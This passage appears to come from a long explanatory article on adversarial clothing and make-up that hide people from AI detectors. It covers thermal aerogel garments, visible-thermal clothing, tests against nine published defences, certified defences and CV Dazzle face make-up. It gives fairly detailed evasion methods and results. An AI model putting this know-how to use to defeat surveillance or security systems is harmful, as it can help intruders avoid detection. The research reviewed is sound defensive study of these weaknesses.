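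These studies also pursue two different goals. A shoplifter wants clothes that people see and ignore, while a soldier wants not to be seen at all. Ratings of naturalness are relevant to the shoplifter's goal. None of these papers ran the test that the soldier's goal requires, which is to measure how long observers take to find the person in pictures of a landscape, with ordinary camouflage as the control.

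### Why ordinary camouflage did almost nothing

Military camouflage works by matching the colours of a particular background and breaking up the outline of the body. It usually has little to match in a room or on a street. At a few metres, the wearer's head, hands and general shape are also still easy to see, and a detector can use all of them.

Training also gives detectors some tolerance for variation in clothing. Annotators label people as "person" whatever they have on, so training rewards a network for ignoring the usual variety of colours and prints. FCOS missed people holding printed posters but still detected people well when the same kind of pattern was on their shirts. Wu and colleagues suggest that this was because the shirts looked more like the clothes in the training photographs.

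Adversarial camouflage overcomes this tolerance through a precise arrangement of shapes and colours, not a general resemblance to camouflage. The Fraunhofer controls had the same colours and number of patches as the optimised patterns, but the detector found their wearers far more easily. One of Wu and colleagues' most effective posters worked poorly when held upside down. A designer arranging shapes by eye is very unlikely to find a combination that an optimisation program needs thousands of steps to reach.

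Random camouflage had apparent success rates of 32 per cent at 9 metres and 49 per cent from one side in the AdvTiles digital test. The camouflage probably did not cause these misses, since detectors miss more people at a distance and from the side anyway, but the comparison included no plain outfit to confirm this.

Ordinary camouflage may still help against software where it matches the background. The Fraunhofer paper cites a finding by Van der Burg and colleagues that detectors such as YOLO can stand in for human observers when armies assess camouflage, although the two differed at close range. The drone test of earth-toned clothes described earlier also suggests this. The AdvTiles result therefore applies to people filmed from nearby in streets and rooms, and a soldier lying in a wood could be much harder to detect in the same clothes.

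## Clothing that also hides its wearer from thermal cameras

Printed camouflage works by changing the visible light that reaches a camera. A thermal camera records infrared radiation instead, so an AdvTiles shirt should look much like a plain one in thermal images.

### What a thermal camera measures

Every object gives off infrared radiation, and gives off more as it gets warmer. A thermal camera turns the strength of this radiation into a greyscale image, usually with warm areas bright and cool ones dark. It works in the dark, and people stand out in its images because they are usually warmer than their surroundings.

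The material of a surface matters as well as its temperature. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, use the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

j = εσT⁴

Here j is the power that each square metre radiates, T is the absolute temperature and σ is a constant. The emissivity, ε, is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well the surface radiates. Huang, Nie and colleagues give an emissivity of about 0.90 for industrial ceramics and 0.15 for polished aluminium, even when a coating makes the aluminium look dark to the eye.

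A surface that radiates poorly also reflects much of the radiation around it. Suppose a shirt with an emissivity of 0.9 and a piece of aluminium film on it are both at 30°C, in a room with walls at 20°C. With reflected radiation included, the shirt appears to the camera to be at about 29°C and the film at about 22°C, almost as cool as the walls.

Dye changes how cloth reflects visible light but has little effect on its emissivity, so a printed pattern normally doesn't show up in a thermal image. In sunlight, however, dark colours absorb more light and become warmer than pale ones, which can make the pattern visible. In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this effect to make printed foam boards for vehicle roofs that show a pattern in both visible and thermal images. They did not test clothing, and the effect disappears at night.

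### Bulbs and aerogel

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, first applied the KU Leuven method to thermal images. The patch worked on a computer, but they had no practical way to reproduce its fine grey speckle in heat. They therefore looked for a component that leaves a simple mark in a thermal image, and chose a small light bulb, which appears as a bright spot that fades outwards in a bell curve. The program optimised only the positions of 22 spots, keeping their size and brightness fixed.

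The team used magnets to fix the bulbs to a 35-centimetre square of cardboard and powered them with batteries, all for less than $5. Several people then walked the same routes with the lit board, a blank board and no board, 3 to 15 metres from the camera and up to 45 degrees to either side. The lit board lowered the average precision (AP) of YOLOv3, retrained on thermal images, by 34 per cent. The blank board lowered it by 15 per cent, so covering the body accounts for almost half of the effect. The lit bulbs are also easy to see at night, when thermal cameras are most useful.

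A year later, *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the bulbs with insulation. The team stuck blocks of aerogel, a light material that conducts heat very poorly, to the outside of a shirt. The blocks keep body heat from reaching the surface, so they appear dark to a thermal camera. The pattern looks like a QR code, with each cell either insulated or bare. Like AdvTexture, it repeats in all directions and is meant to work wherever it is cut.

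Five volunteers turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 metres from the camera. The shirt lowered YOLOv3's AP by 65 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for a random arrangement of blocks and 4 per cent for ordinary clothing. Insulating the whole garment lowered AP by only 23 per cent, probably because a dark body with a warm head and hands still has the outline of a person.

The garment's materials cost less than $50, but it took seven people 15 days to make, according to Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*. Their newer design is an ordinary-looking coat with 36 aerogel squares hidden inside. The squares keep the thin fabric over them cool, so the pattern appears only in thermal images. The coat hid its wearers from YOLOv9 in 80 per cent of images indoors and 77 per cent outdoors. A coat with randomly placed squares did so in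 27 and 23 per cent, and an ordinary coat in 7 and 8 per cent.

The coat's success rate dropped quickly beyond 8 metres, and fell from 81 to 61 per cent when the wearer crossed their arms. Above about 30°C, the squares become almost as warm as the body, so the pattern fades. An ordinary camera would detect the wearer as easily as anyone else in a coat.

### How a detector combines two images

Some systems therefore point a visible-light camera and a thermal camera at the same scene. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, a study from May 2026, attacked four arrangements:

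- Early fusion stacks the two images into one, so that each pixel has a heat value as well as red, green and blue, and runs a single network on the result.
- Mid-fusion processes each image separately at first, then joins the networks' intermediate results before drawing any boxes.
- Late fusion runs a complete detector on each image and merges the boxes and scores.
- Independent detectors each report their own boxes, and the operator decides what to do when they disagree.

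Clothing that reliably evades any of these needs a visible pattern and a heat pattern on the same limited area of cloth, and each can interfere with the other. Aluminium film makes a good cold patch but covers the print beneath it. An earlier design by Kim and colleagues used transparent low-emissivity films, but these block 30 per cent of the light and so make the print fainter.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues put the two materials side by side instead. They divide the clothing into squares 25 millimetres wide, each of which is either printed cloth or aluminium film. A printed square can have any colour, but its heat value is that of the clothed body. A film square looks cold, but its colour is fixed. For square i, the program uses

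Xᵢ = pᵢ × (printed colour, body heat) + (1 − pᵢ) × (film colour, film heat)

where pᵢ is 1 for cloth and 0 for film.

Changing a square from cloth to film alters both patterns at once and, as with the choice of tiles in AdvTiles, gradient descent cannot make the change directly. The program therefore lets pᵢ take values between 0 and 1 during optimisation. At each step, it picks about 70 per cent of the squares at random, treats each as either cloth or film, and adjusts only the colours. In the remaining squares, it adjusts only pᵢ. At the end, it rounds every pᵢ to 0 or 1. Without the random division, the success rate in simulation fell from 100 to 79 per cent against the early-fusion detector and from 99 to 46 per cent against the thermal detector.

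As with AdvCaT, the program optimises the pattern on a 3D model of a clothed person, but it uses a thermal image as well as a visible one. A tailor then made the printed cloth into a shirt and trousers and stuck film 0.1 millimetres thick on the marked squares.

### The test with five volunteers

An iPhone and a thermal camera simultaneously recorded five volunteers in groups of two to four. The volunteers wore the computed clothing, clothing with a random pattern of print and film, or ordinary clothes, or held an earlier patch that Wei and colleagues had designed for both kinds of camera. The recordings were made indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from all sides. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues took one pair of images per second from the 116 videos, for a total of 5,220 pairs. The table shows how often each detector missed the person.

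| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Earlier patch | Computed clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Mid-fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| YOLOv11, visible only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| YOLOv11, thermal only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

The random pattern had almost no effect, so the arrangement of the squares matters, not the presence of film. Compared with the random pattern, the attack gains between 52 and 64 points, which is a large effect for a test with real people, varied distances and all angles.

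However, the scoring probably overstates how well the clothing works. A detection counted only if its confidence score was at least 0.6 and its intersection over union (IoU) with the person was at least 0.5. The same IoU threshold had exaggerated AdvTexture's success against Faster R-CNN, and Zhu, Zeng and colleagues give no results for a stricter IoU test. Their main text also breaks success down by distance and angle only for the simulation, where the clothing worked in 99.6 per cent of images on average, compared with an average of 71 per cent for real clothes.

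These results are for clothing patterns computed with access to the detectors. In simulation, a pattern computed for the early-fusion detector hid the person from the late-fusion one in only 11 per cent of images. Patterns computed for any one of the fusion detectors succeeded in 1 per cent of images or fewer against the pair of independent YOLOv11 detectors. The same patterns succeeded in 49 to 92 per cent of images against another independent pair, based on Deformable DETR, so independence alone does not explain the failures against YOLOv11.

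Zhu, Zeng and colleagues also computed one pattern against all four arrangements at once. In simulation, it succeeded in 76 to 99 per cent of images against four detectors not used to compute it.

### Whether a second sensor solves the problem

There is some evidence that a second sensor helps protect a detector when an attacker targets only one of them. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) found that detectors using both a camera and lidar, which measures distance with a laser, withstood such attacks better than detectors with a single sensor. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) notes that engineers often regard extra sensors as a defence because one can check the other, but it describes a way to attack camera-and-lidar detectors through the camera alone.

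In the 2026 clothing test, the three fusion detectors missed the wearer more often than either single-camera detector did. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that adding a second camera is enough to detect the wearer. It doesn't show that fusion makes detection worse, because the detectors also differed in design, and the fusion detectors missed more people in ordinary clothes too.

How the operator combines the two cameras may matter more than how many there are. The two YOLOv11 detectors missed the wearer in 61 and 64 per cent of images. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person in 39 per cent of images, and at least one would in 86 per cent. An operator who waits for both detectors to agree would therefore make evasion easier than with one camera. Raising an alarm when either detector finds someone would make evasion much harder, but would also pass on the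 false alarms of both.

The two detectors' misses are probably not independent, since both patterns are harder to make out from far away. The true rate at which both detectors miss the wearer could be between 26 and 61 per cent.

Fusion can also introduce a weakness, because fusion detectors rely on a person or vehicle appearing in the same place in both images. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) exploited this by editing the images to shift the target's heat image by up to 48 pixels horizontally and vertically, depending on the target's size. A pedestrian cannot edit the images, but two cameras that take their pictures at slightly different moments can produce a similar mismatch when someone moves.

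### What the second camera costs the wearer

Cloth and aluminium film are cheap, but the clothing is hard to design and inconvenient. The wearer needs a thermal model of the clothing, a pattern computed for two cameras, and a full outfit with film stuck on by hand. The squares of film and computed colours are also likely to attract attention, and Zhu, Zeng and colleagues did not test how people react to them.

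*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a T-shirt designed to evade both visible-light and thermal detectors. It looks plain black until its wearer switches it on. Heating pads under the cloth then turn a layer of black dye transparent, which reveals a printed pattern, and the shape of the pads makes another pattern in the thermal image. The wearer has to carry a power bank and a temperature controller, and wait 50 seconds for the full effect. The team reports that the shirt works against both kinds of detector at up to 30 metres, but only within 35 degrees of head-on. Since the dye changes at about 30°C, hot weather could reveal the printed pattern at the wrong time.

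Hot weather may be a problem for aluminium film too. If the surroundings are as warm as the clothing, the radiation the film reflects makes up for the radiation it doesn't emit, and the film looks the same as the cloth. Film that reflects a clear sky still looks dark, because the sky is cold in thermal infrared. The test with five volunteers includes no separate results for hot weather.

### Radar, depth and motion

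The designers tested neither the 2025 T-shirt nor the 2026 clothing against radar or depth sensors such as lidar. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, so aluminium film might make its wearer easier for radar to detect. A thin film changes the body's colour and apparent temperature but not its shape, which lidar measures.

Near-infrared cameras might also reveal the wearer. They record reflected light just beyond the red end of the spectrum, not body heat, and dyes that match in visible light can differ there. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) found that the median contrast of camouflaged objects was about twice as high in near-infrared bands as in visible ones. That result is for ordinary camouflage, so it doesn't show how well a computed pattern would hide its wearer.

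Motion is the easiest signal to add because it needs no new sensor. Software that flags anything moving would still flag the wearer, though with its usual false alarms. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues scored each pair of images separately and did not test a tracker. If the mid-fusion detector misses the wearer in 76.5 per cent of images and the misses are independent, the chance of escaping detection in ten images in a row is only 7 per cent. In practice, misses tend to come in runs while the wearer faces one way or stays at one distance, so long runs are more likely than this calculation suggests. The videos could have shown how long those runs lasted, but the study reports only the share of images.

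## One outfit tested against nine defences

Engineers have also proposed ways to protect detectors from adversarial patterns without adding a sensor. In October 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested nine of these defences against one shirt and one pair of trousers. They report in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* that the outfit hid its wearers from an undefended detector in about 96 per cent of video frames, and from each defended detector in at least 64.84 per cent.

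### Four kinds of defence

Five of the nine defences mask or weaken suspicious regions of the image before the detector runs. One of them, Jedi, slides a small window across the image and calculates the entropy of the pixels in it:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of pixels with brightness k. A window of uniform grey has an entropy of 0, and one with 16 equally common greys has an entropy of 4. Computed patterns tend to have high entropy because their pixels vary widely. Jedi treats high-entropy windows as parts of a patch, uses a small neural network to complete the patch's outline, and fills the region with plausible new pixels. Two other defences, LGS and IDBD, also rely on simple statistics, such as how sharply brightness changes. SAC and NAPGuard instead use networks trained to find patches.

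Two defences limit unusually strong signals inside the detector. A convolutional detector converts each area of the image into a list of numbers, called features. Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) is based on the observation that these lists usually have a larger norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) where there is a patch. It sets a maximum norm and scales down any list that exceeds it. If the maximum is 2, the features (3, 4), whose norm is 5, become (1.2, 1.6). The other defence, APE, first locates areas with abnormal features and clips features only there.

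Adversarial training changes the detector itself:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with every pixel of δ between −ε and ε

For each training image x, a program finds the change δ that most increases the detector's loss L, given the annotators' labels y. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers θ to reduce the average loss, E, on the changed images. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested a version in which ε, the limit on δ, was 4/255, so no pixel could change by more than 4 of its 255 brightness levels. The detector therefore trained on faint noise that looks nothing like a printed shirt.

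The ninth defence, the Universal Defensive Frame (UDF), adds a border of computed pixels to the image. Its designers optimised the border and an attacking patch together, adjusting the patch to hide people from the detector and the border to make the detector find them again. Every image then gets the same border.

### Larger patches

Most designers had tested their defences on patches of a fixed size relative to the person. In the KU Leuven setting, each side of the patch is a fifth of the diagonal of the person's box. Zhang, Hu and colleagues enlarged the patch to see whether FNC would still work. At the original size, the defended Faster R-CNN kept an average precision (AP) of at least 53 per cent against every patch they tried, compared with 37 per cent for the undefended detector.

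When the sides were one and a half times as long, a patch optimised against the defended detector lowered that detector's AP to about the same level as the undefended detector's. Patches optimised against the undefended detector still left the defended detector's AP above 60 per cent. The larger patches covered two and a quarter times as much of the picture but had no extra pixels to optimise, because all the patches had 300 by 300 pixels.

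Few people could carry a board that size without attracting attention, but clothes cover even more of the body.

### The texture in simulation

The team optimised its texture on a 3D model of a clothed person, as with AdvCaT, but let every pixel take any colour because the clothes did not have to look natural. The program also shifted the texture slightly at random to allow for tailoring errors and different body shapes.

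The undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.52 per cent with a random texture and 0.03 per cent with the adversarial texture. With seven of the defences, the adversarial texture still reduced AP to 5.32 per cent or less, although the program had not taken any of them into account. AP was 7.59 per cent with FNC and 62.65 per cent with adversarial training, the only defence that made a large difference.

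The team then ran adaptive attacks, optimising a new texture against each of these last two defences. This reduced AP to 5.97 per cent for adversarial training and 0.91 per cent for FNC. However, each new texture was weaker against some other defence. The one for adversarial training left FNC with an AP of 22.30 per cent. To get a texture that worked against all nine defences, the team optimised it on three models at once: the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one and the one with FNC. With this texture, none of the defences had an AP above 17.24 per cent.

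### Two wearers in front of a camera

The team printed four outfits, one for each of the three targets and one for all three together. Two people between 178 and 188 centimetres tall wore them and turned in circles 4 metres from a camera. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN missed them.

| Defence | Outfit made for undefended detector | Outfit made for adversarial training | Outfit made for FNC | Outfit made for all three |
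|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
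| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |

All these percentages are multiples of 1/128, so the team probably scored 128 frames per outfit. That is a small sample, especially because neighbouring frames of two people turning look very similar.

The scoring may also overstate the outfit's success. A detection counted only if the box had a confidence score above 0.5 and an intersection over union (IoU) with the person above 0.5. The same IoU threshold had greatly exaggerated AdvTexture's success against Faster R-CNN, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no results for a lower threshold.

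The physical test also had no plain outfit as a control, but the results for the adversarially trained detector provide a rough substitute. That detector missed wearers of the first outfit in 5.47 per cent of frames, so its ordinary miss rate in this setting was presumably no higher. If so, the pattern accounts for at least 59 of the 65 percentage points in the combined outfit's success rate against it.

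The nine defences were also less varied than they might sound. All of them protected a Faster R-CNN, and most were filters around the same trained network. In simulation, textures computed for another detector, FCOS, reduced its AP to below 7 per cent with every defence, but nobody wore those textures in front of a camera.

### What an adaptive attack changes

Adversarial training looks like a nearly complete solution in the first column of the table, at 5.47 per cent, but a poor one in the second, at 76.56 per cent. The second figure is higher because the second outfit's designers had access to the defended detector and optimised the outfit against it.

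Testing a defence only on clothes designed before it was added can therefore be very misleading. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (April 2026) ran an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN on videos of people wearing real AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes. Its AP was 99 per cent for AdvTexture and 100 per cent for AdvCaT, compared with 0.2 and 6 per cent without the defence. All the clothes had been designed to fool the undefended detector. In simulation, the defended detector's AP was 29 per cent against AdvTexture patterns optimised to fool it.

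The good results still matter to an operator, since someone who buys or copies an old pattern would probably be caught. An adaptive attack takes more work and requires a copy of the defended model, or a good guess at it, but several research groups publish their defended models for download. The combined outfit also succeeded against seven defences that the team had left out of the optimisation, so an intruder may not need to know exactly which defence is running.

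Other clothing has got past some of the same defences. Zhu and colleagues tested the visible-thermal clothing described earlier against eight, including adversarial training, Jedi and NAPGuard, and report that it still succeeded in at least 70 per cent of cases. Huang and colleagues also report getting past NAPGuard. The AdvTiles paper reports no tests against defences in its main text.

Published results for defences are hard to compare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found earlier evaluations inconsistent and incomplete, and introduced a common benchmark with 11 defences and 13 patch attacks.

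### Defences that changed nothing or made things worse

With SAC and NAPGuard, the detector's scores for all four outfits were exactly the same as with no defence. Probably neither program detected a patch, so the detector received an unchanged image. Both were trained on patches, which have edges that separate them from the surrounding clothes, and an outfit printed all over has no such edges. A fault in the set-up could also produce these figures, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues do not explain.

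SAC does react to some patterns. In the 2026 test with real clothes, it raised AP for AdvTexture from 0.2 to 61 per cent but did not change AP for AdvCaT. AdvTexture began as a repeating patch, so it may look more like SAC's training examples. In the 2025 simulation, SAC also reacted to harmless random textures, lowering AP for people wearing them from 88.52 to 48.46 per cent.

Jedi sometimes helped the wearer avoid detection. The detector missed the outfit made for FNC in 78.12 per cent of frames with no defence and in 96.88 per cent with Jedi. This may be because masking a shirt and trousers removes most of the evidence that anyone is there, while masking a 40-centimetre patch leaves most of the person visible.

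Jedi's results also show that a defence that does well in simulation may not do as well in physical tests. Against the combined texture, Jedi had the highest AP of the nine defences in simulation but came fifth in the physical test. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that its earlier success depended on unrealistic rendering.

### Side views and distance

The defences generally worked best when the wearer stood side-on, with less of the pattern in view. From straight in front, the combined outfit beat every defence more than 80 per cent of the time. The defences are therefore unreliable for a camera at the end of a corridor, because people walk straight towards it.

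Averaged over all angles, the outfit's success rate fell with distance against every defence except adversarial training and Jedi, but stayed above 20 per cent throughout. Adversarially trained detectors are worse at finding small objects, so they might have missed some distant wearers in any clothes. Against LGS and UDF, the success rate dropped sharply beyond about 6 metres when the wearer faced towards or away from the camera.

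Huang and colleagues point out that a camera tilted down by more than 45 degrees is partly protected because it records less of the wearer's torso. They also expect a system that combines evidence over many frames to resist the outfit better than a detector that processes each frame separately.

### Training on patches and faint noise

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, June 2025) describes adversarial training designed for patterns that people can print. It is the most direct reply to these attacks, and it was released before the nine-defence study in October. Three researchers worked on both papers, but the nine-defence study does not include PBCAT.

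Training on patches alone teaches a detector little about clothes, and training on faint noise alone does not prepare it for strong local patterns. PBCAT combines the two. For each training image, the program does the following:

1. It gives each labelled object a 50 per cent chance of receiving a square patch, placed at random near the middle of its box. The patch's sides are about 28 per cent as long as the box's diagonal.
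2. It divides the patch into 64 small squares and calculates how strongly changes in each would affect the detector's loss. It keeps the 32 with the strongest effect.
3. It changes the pixels in those squares by up to 64 of 255 brightness levels, in the direction that increases the loss.
4. It adds noise of up to 4 levels to the whole image.
5. It adjusts the detector to find the objects anyway.

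The patch's position must be random because a fixed position would reveal where the object's box should be. To save time, the program calculates the next changes to both the image and the detector in a single backward pass.

The table gives the AP of three versions of Faster R-CNN. The attacks are digital, and for each version the researchers optimised the pattern against the defended model.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | KU Leuven patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
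|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.8 points on the Inria photographs, but on computer-generated people without an adversarial pattern, AP rose from 86.4 to 92.5 per cent. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training on noise.

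Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. With patches alone, AP was 1.6 per cent against AdvTexture and 0.8 per cent against AdvCaT, hardly better than no defence. Adding noise raised these figures to 24.9 and 19.5 per cent, and choosing the squares by their effect on the loss accounts for the rest of the improvement. The paper gives both 60.2 and 63.3 per cent for what appears to be the same model against AdvTexture, so small differences between versions mean little.

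Enlarging the training patches made the detector worse, even though it seems the obvious way to prepare for clothes. Li and colleagues suspect that a large, strong pattern leaves too little of the object intact for the network to learn from.

The benefit varied by detector. With PBCAT, FCOS had an AP of 55.1 per cent against AdvTexture but only 26.0 per cent against AdvCaT. DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, had an AP of 16.8 per cent against AdvTexture and 56.8 per cent against AdvCaT.

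Li and colleagues did not try PBCAT on YOLO models, because it must start from an adversarially trained network and none was available for YOLO. When Zhang, Chang and colleagues trained a modified YOLOv8 on faint noise, its AP on ordinary Inria photographs was only 66 per cent, so adversarial training may reduce ordinary accuracy much more in some of the most popular detectors.

### Whether anyone has broken PBCAT

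Nobody appears to have published a successful attack on PBCAT, or even seriously attempted one. PBCAT's AP of about 60 per cent, measured against its designers' own attacks, also leaves room for many missed detections.

The physical evidence is thin. Li and colleagues ran the detector on four existing videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes and report that it found the people in most frames. Those clothes were not adaptive. The researchers argue that tests in simulation are enough because patterns weaken when printed. Patterns usually do, but Jedi's results show that a defence can also weaken outside simulation.

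The most useful missing test would use the October outfit's method against PBCAT. AdvTexture has to repeat like a tile and AdvCaT has to look like camouflage, but the October texture had neither restriction. Adaptive versions of the two restricted patterns left detectors trained on faint noise with an AP of 30 to 40 per cent, while the unrestricted texture left them with 6 per cent. PBCAT might lose a similar share of its accuracy in that test.

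The same gap affects a newer defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which Zhang, Chang and colleagues published in April 2026. ASD measures contrast between neighbouring pixels at three scales and blurs areas where it is too high. At the finest scale, it takes blocks of four pixels, with brightness a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and calculates

D = (b + d − a − c) / 2

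along with similar values for the vertical and diagonal directions. If the left-hand pixels have a brightness of 0.4 and the right-hand ones 0.6, D is 0.2. The threshold is 0.17, so ASD would blur an area full of such stripes. It then runs the detector on the original image and three blurred versions and merges the boxes.

On its own, ASD had an AP of 16 per cent against adaptive AdvTexture patterns and 5 per cent against AdvCaT, because an attacker can keep the contrast low. Combined with a detector trained on faint noise, it reached 70 and 55 per cent. The ASD and PBCAT studies report almost the same results for noise training alone, so the two defences can be roughly compared. The combination did better than PBCAT against AdvTexture and about as well against AdvCaT, but ASD makes detection two and a half times slower.

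Zhang, Chang and colleagues argue that the combination leaves attackers few options, because any pattern with low enough contrast to escape blurring must be a small change of the kind the detector has trained on. But they prove only the reverse, that small changes produce low contrast. Replacing a plain white shirt with a plain black one changes every pixel of the shirt greatly but creates no contrast within it. An attacker might therefore use large areas of colour with gradual transitions, though it is unknown whether such a pattern could hide anyone.

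### Defences with mathematical guarantees

A guarantee would end the cycle of defence and adaptive attack, at least within its assumptions. *DetectorGuard* (2021) describes the first provable defence against patches that hide objects. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) improved on it by using masks. If a mask covers the whole patch, the patch can't affect what the detector finds in the rest of the image.

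ObjectSeeker works without knowing where the patch is. It divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the reverse, which makes 120 masked images. Any line that doesn't cross the patch gives one image in which the patch is fully blacked out. ObjectSeeker then combines the boxes from the masked images with those from the original and removes duplicates in a way that an attacker cannot exploit.

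To certify an object in a test photograph, a second program checks, for every position the patch could take, whether the detector finds the object in at least one image without the patch, with a box good enough to survive the removal of duplicates. If the object passes for every position, no pattern on a patch of that size can hide it, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

The guarantee covers few objects. With a single square patch filling 1 per cent of the image, Xiang and colleagues certified 15.5 per cent of the objects in the COCO photographs when the patch could lie on the object, and 41.5 per cent when it had to be far away. The detector found 60 per cent of the objects without an attack. For patches on the object, *DetectorGuard* certified 3.0 per cent. In these figures, an object counts as detected if a correctly labelled box covers any part of it, so the box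 may fit poorly.

Clothes violate these assumptions about patch size and position. In an image of 640 by 640 pixels, 1 per cent is a square 64 pixels wide. A person near the camera might have a bounding box 150 pixels wide and 400 tall, and if clothes fill half of it, the pattern covers about 7 per cent of the image. Certified recall for patches on the object falls as the patch grows. Treating the shirt and trousers as separate patches doesn't help much. With two patches of half a per cent each, Xiang and colleagues certified only 5.1 per cent of objects in a small test on another photo dataset.

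Any mask that removes the whole outfit also removes most of the wearer. A vertical line cannot separate the pattern from the body, because the clothes are as wide as the person. A horizontal line at the collar leaves only the head, and one at the ankles leaves only the feet. ObjectSeeker could still guarantee a detection if the underlying detector reliably found people from their heads alone, but a hood or face mask printed with the same pattern would prevent that.

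## Make-up, glasses and masks against face recognition

Someone at a demonstration may not mind that software draws a box labelled "person" around them, as long as it can't tell who they are. To identify someone by their face, the software has to find the face and then match it to a stored one, and people have tried to disrupt both steps. Adam Harvey's *CV Dazzle*, a 2010 master's thesis at New York University, aimed to disrupt the first step, face detection, with make-up and hairstyles. Harvey named it after the bold "dazzle" patterns that navies painted on ships in the First World War.

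### Breaking up the light and dark areas of a face

Harvey targeted the Viola-Jones detector, then by far the most common way to find faces. It slides a window across the image at many sizes and, as DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines* describes, compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside it. In most faces, the eyes are darker than both the cheeks and the bridge of the nose.

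Each comparison checks whether one area is brighter than another by more than a threshold. If the cheeks have an average brightness of 150 and the eyes 90, the difference is 60, and the comparison counts in favour of a face if the threshold is, for instance, 25. Dark make-up that lowers the cheeks to 110 and a pale patch that raises the eye area to 105 reduce the difference to 5, so the comparison counts against a face.

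The detector groups these comparisons into 20 to 25 stages. Each stage adds up the results of its comparisons and passes the window on only if the total is high enough. The detector rejects a window as soon as it fails a stage, which makes the detector fast but easy to fool. If a bare face has a 99 per cent chance of passing each of 22 stages, and the stages are independent, it passes them all 80 per cent of the time. If make-up lowers the chance at each stage to 90 per cent, the face passes all 22 only 10 per cent of the time.

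To find out what the detector relied on, Harvey used a genetic algorithm to search for the images it scored as most like a face. These images had dark eye areas, a steady nose bridge, darkness under the nose and strong symmetry. His designs therefore hung hair over one eye or the nose bridge, and put light make-up on dark skin or dark make-up on light skin, differently on each side of the face.

Harvey tested five of these looks on four versions of the detector, three for faces seen from the front and one for profiles. Nineteen of the 20 combinations blocked detection. The profile results mean little because the models posed much as they would for a passport photo, and a profile detector might miss a bare face in that pose too. Harvey lists no results for the same models without make-up. He warns that overhead light moves the shadows and changes the outcome.

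In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues later confirmed that this detector was easy to fool. They altered photographs of 20 faces to fail only its first stage, and the detector missed 19 of them. When they added accessories such as a blond wig, a winter hat and black paint under the eyes before altering the pixels, it missed all 20, and the pixel changes needed were much smaller. They didn't test this on real faces.

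Harvey writes that security systems dropped Viola-Jones between about 2013 and 2016, although Sharif and colleagues still called it dominant in October 2016. Since 2016, Harvey has advised against using the first five looks. Later detectors are neural networks that don't depend on a fixed series of brightness comparisons, so there is no particular reason to expect the old make-up to work on them. Harvey describes CV Dazzle as a technique rather than a pattern, and says that people who report that it fails have probably tried an old look on a new algorithm. In 2020 he designed two looks against neural networks, but he reports no recognition results for them on his page.

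### How software matches a face

Engineers call the list of numbers that represents a face a vector, and it usually has 512 to 2,048 entries. A recognition network learns to give similar vectors to photographs of the same person and different ones to photographs of different people. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two face vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A simplified example with two numbers per face shows how a disguise can prevent a match. The database stores Anna's face as (3, 4), and the system accepts a match above 0.9. A new photograph of Anna gives (4, 3), with a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, so the system recognises her. A photograph of her with face paint gives (5, 0), which lowers the similarity to 0.6, so the system reports no match.

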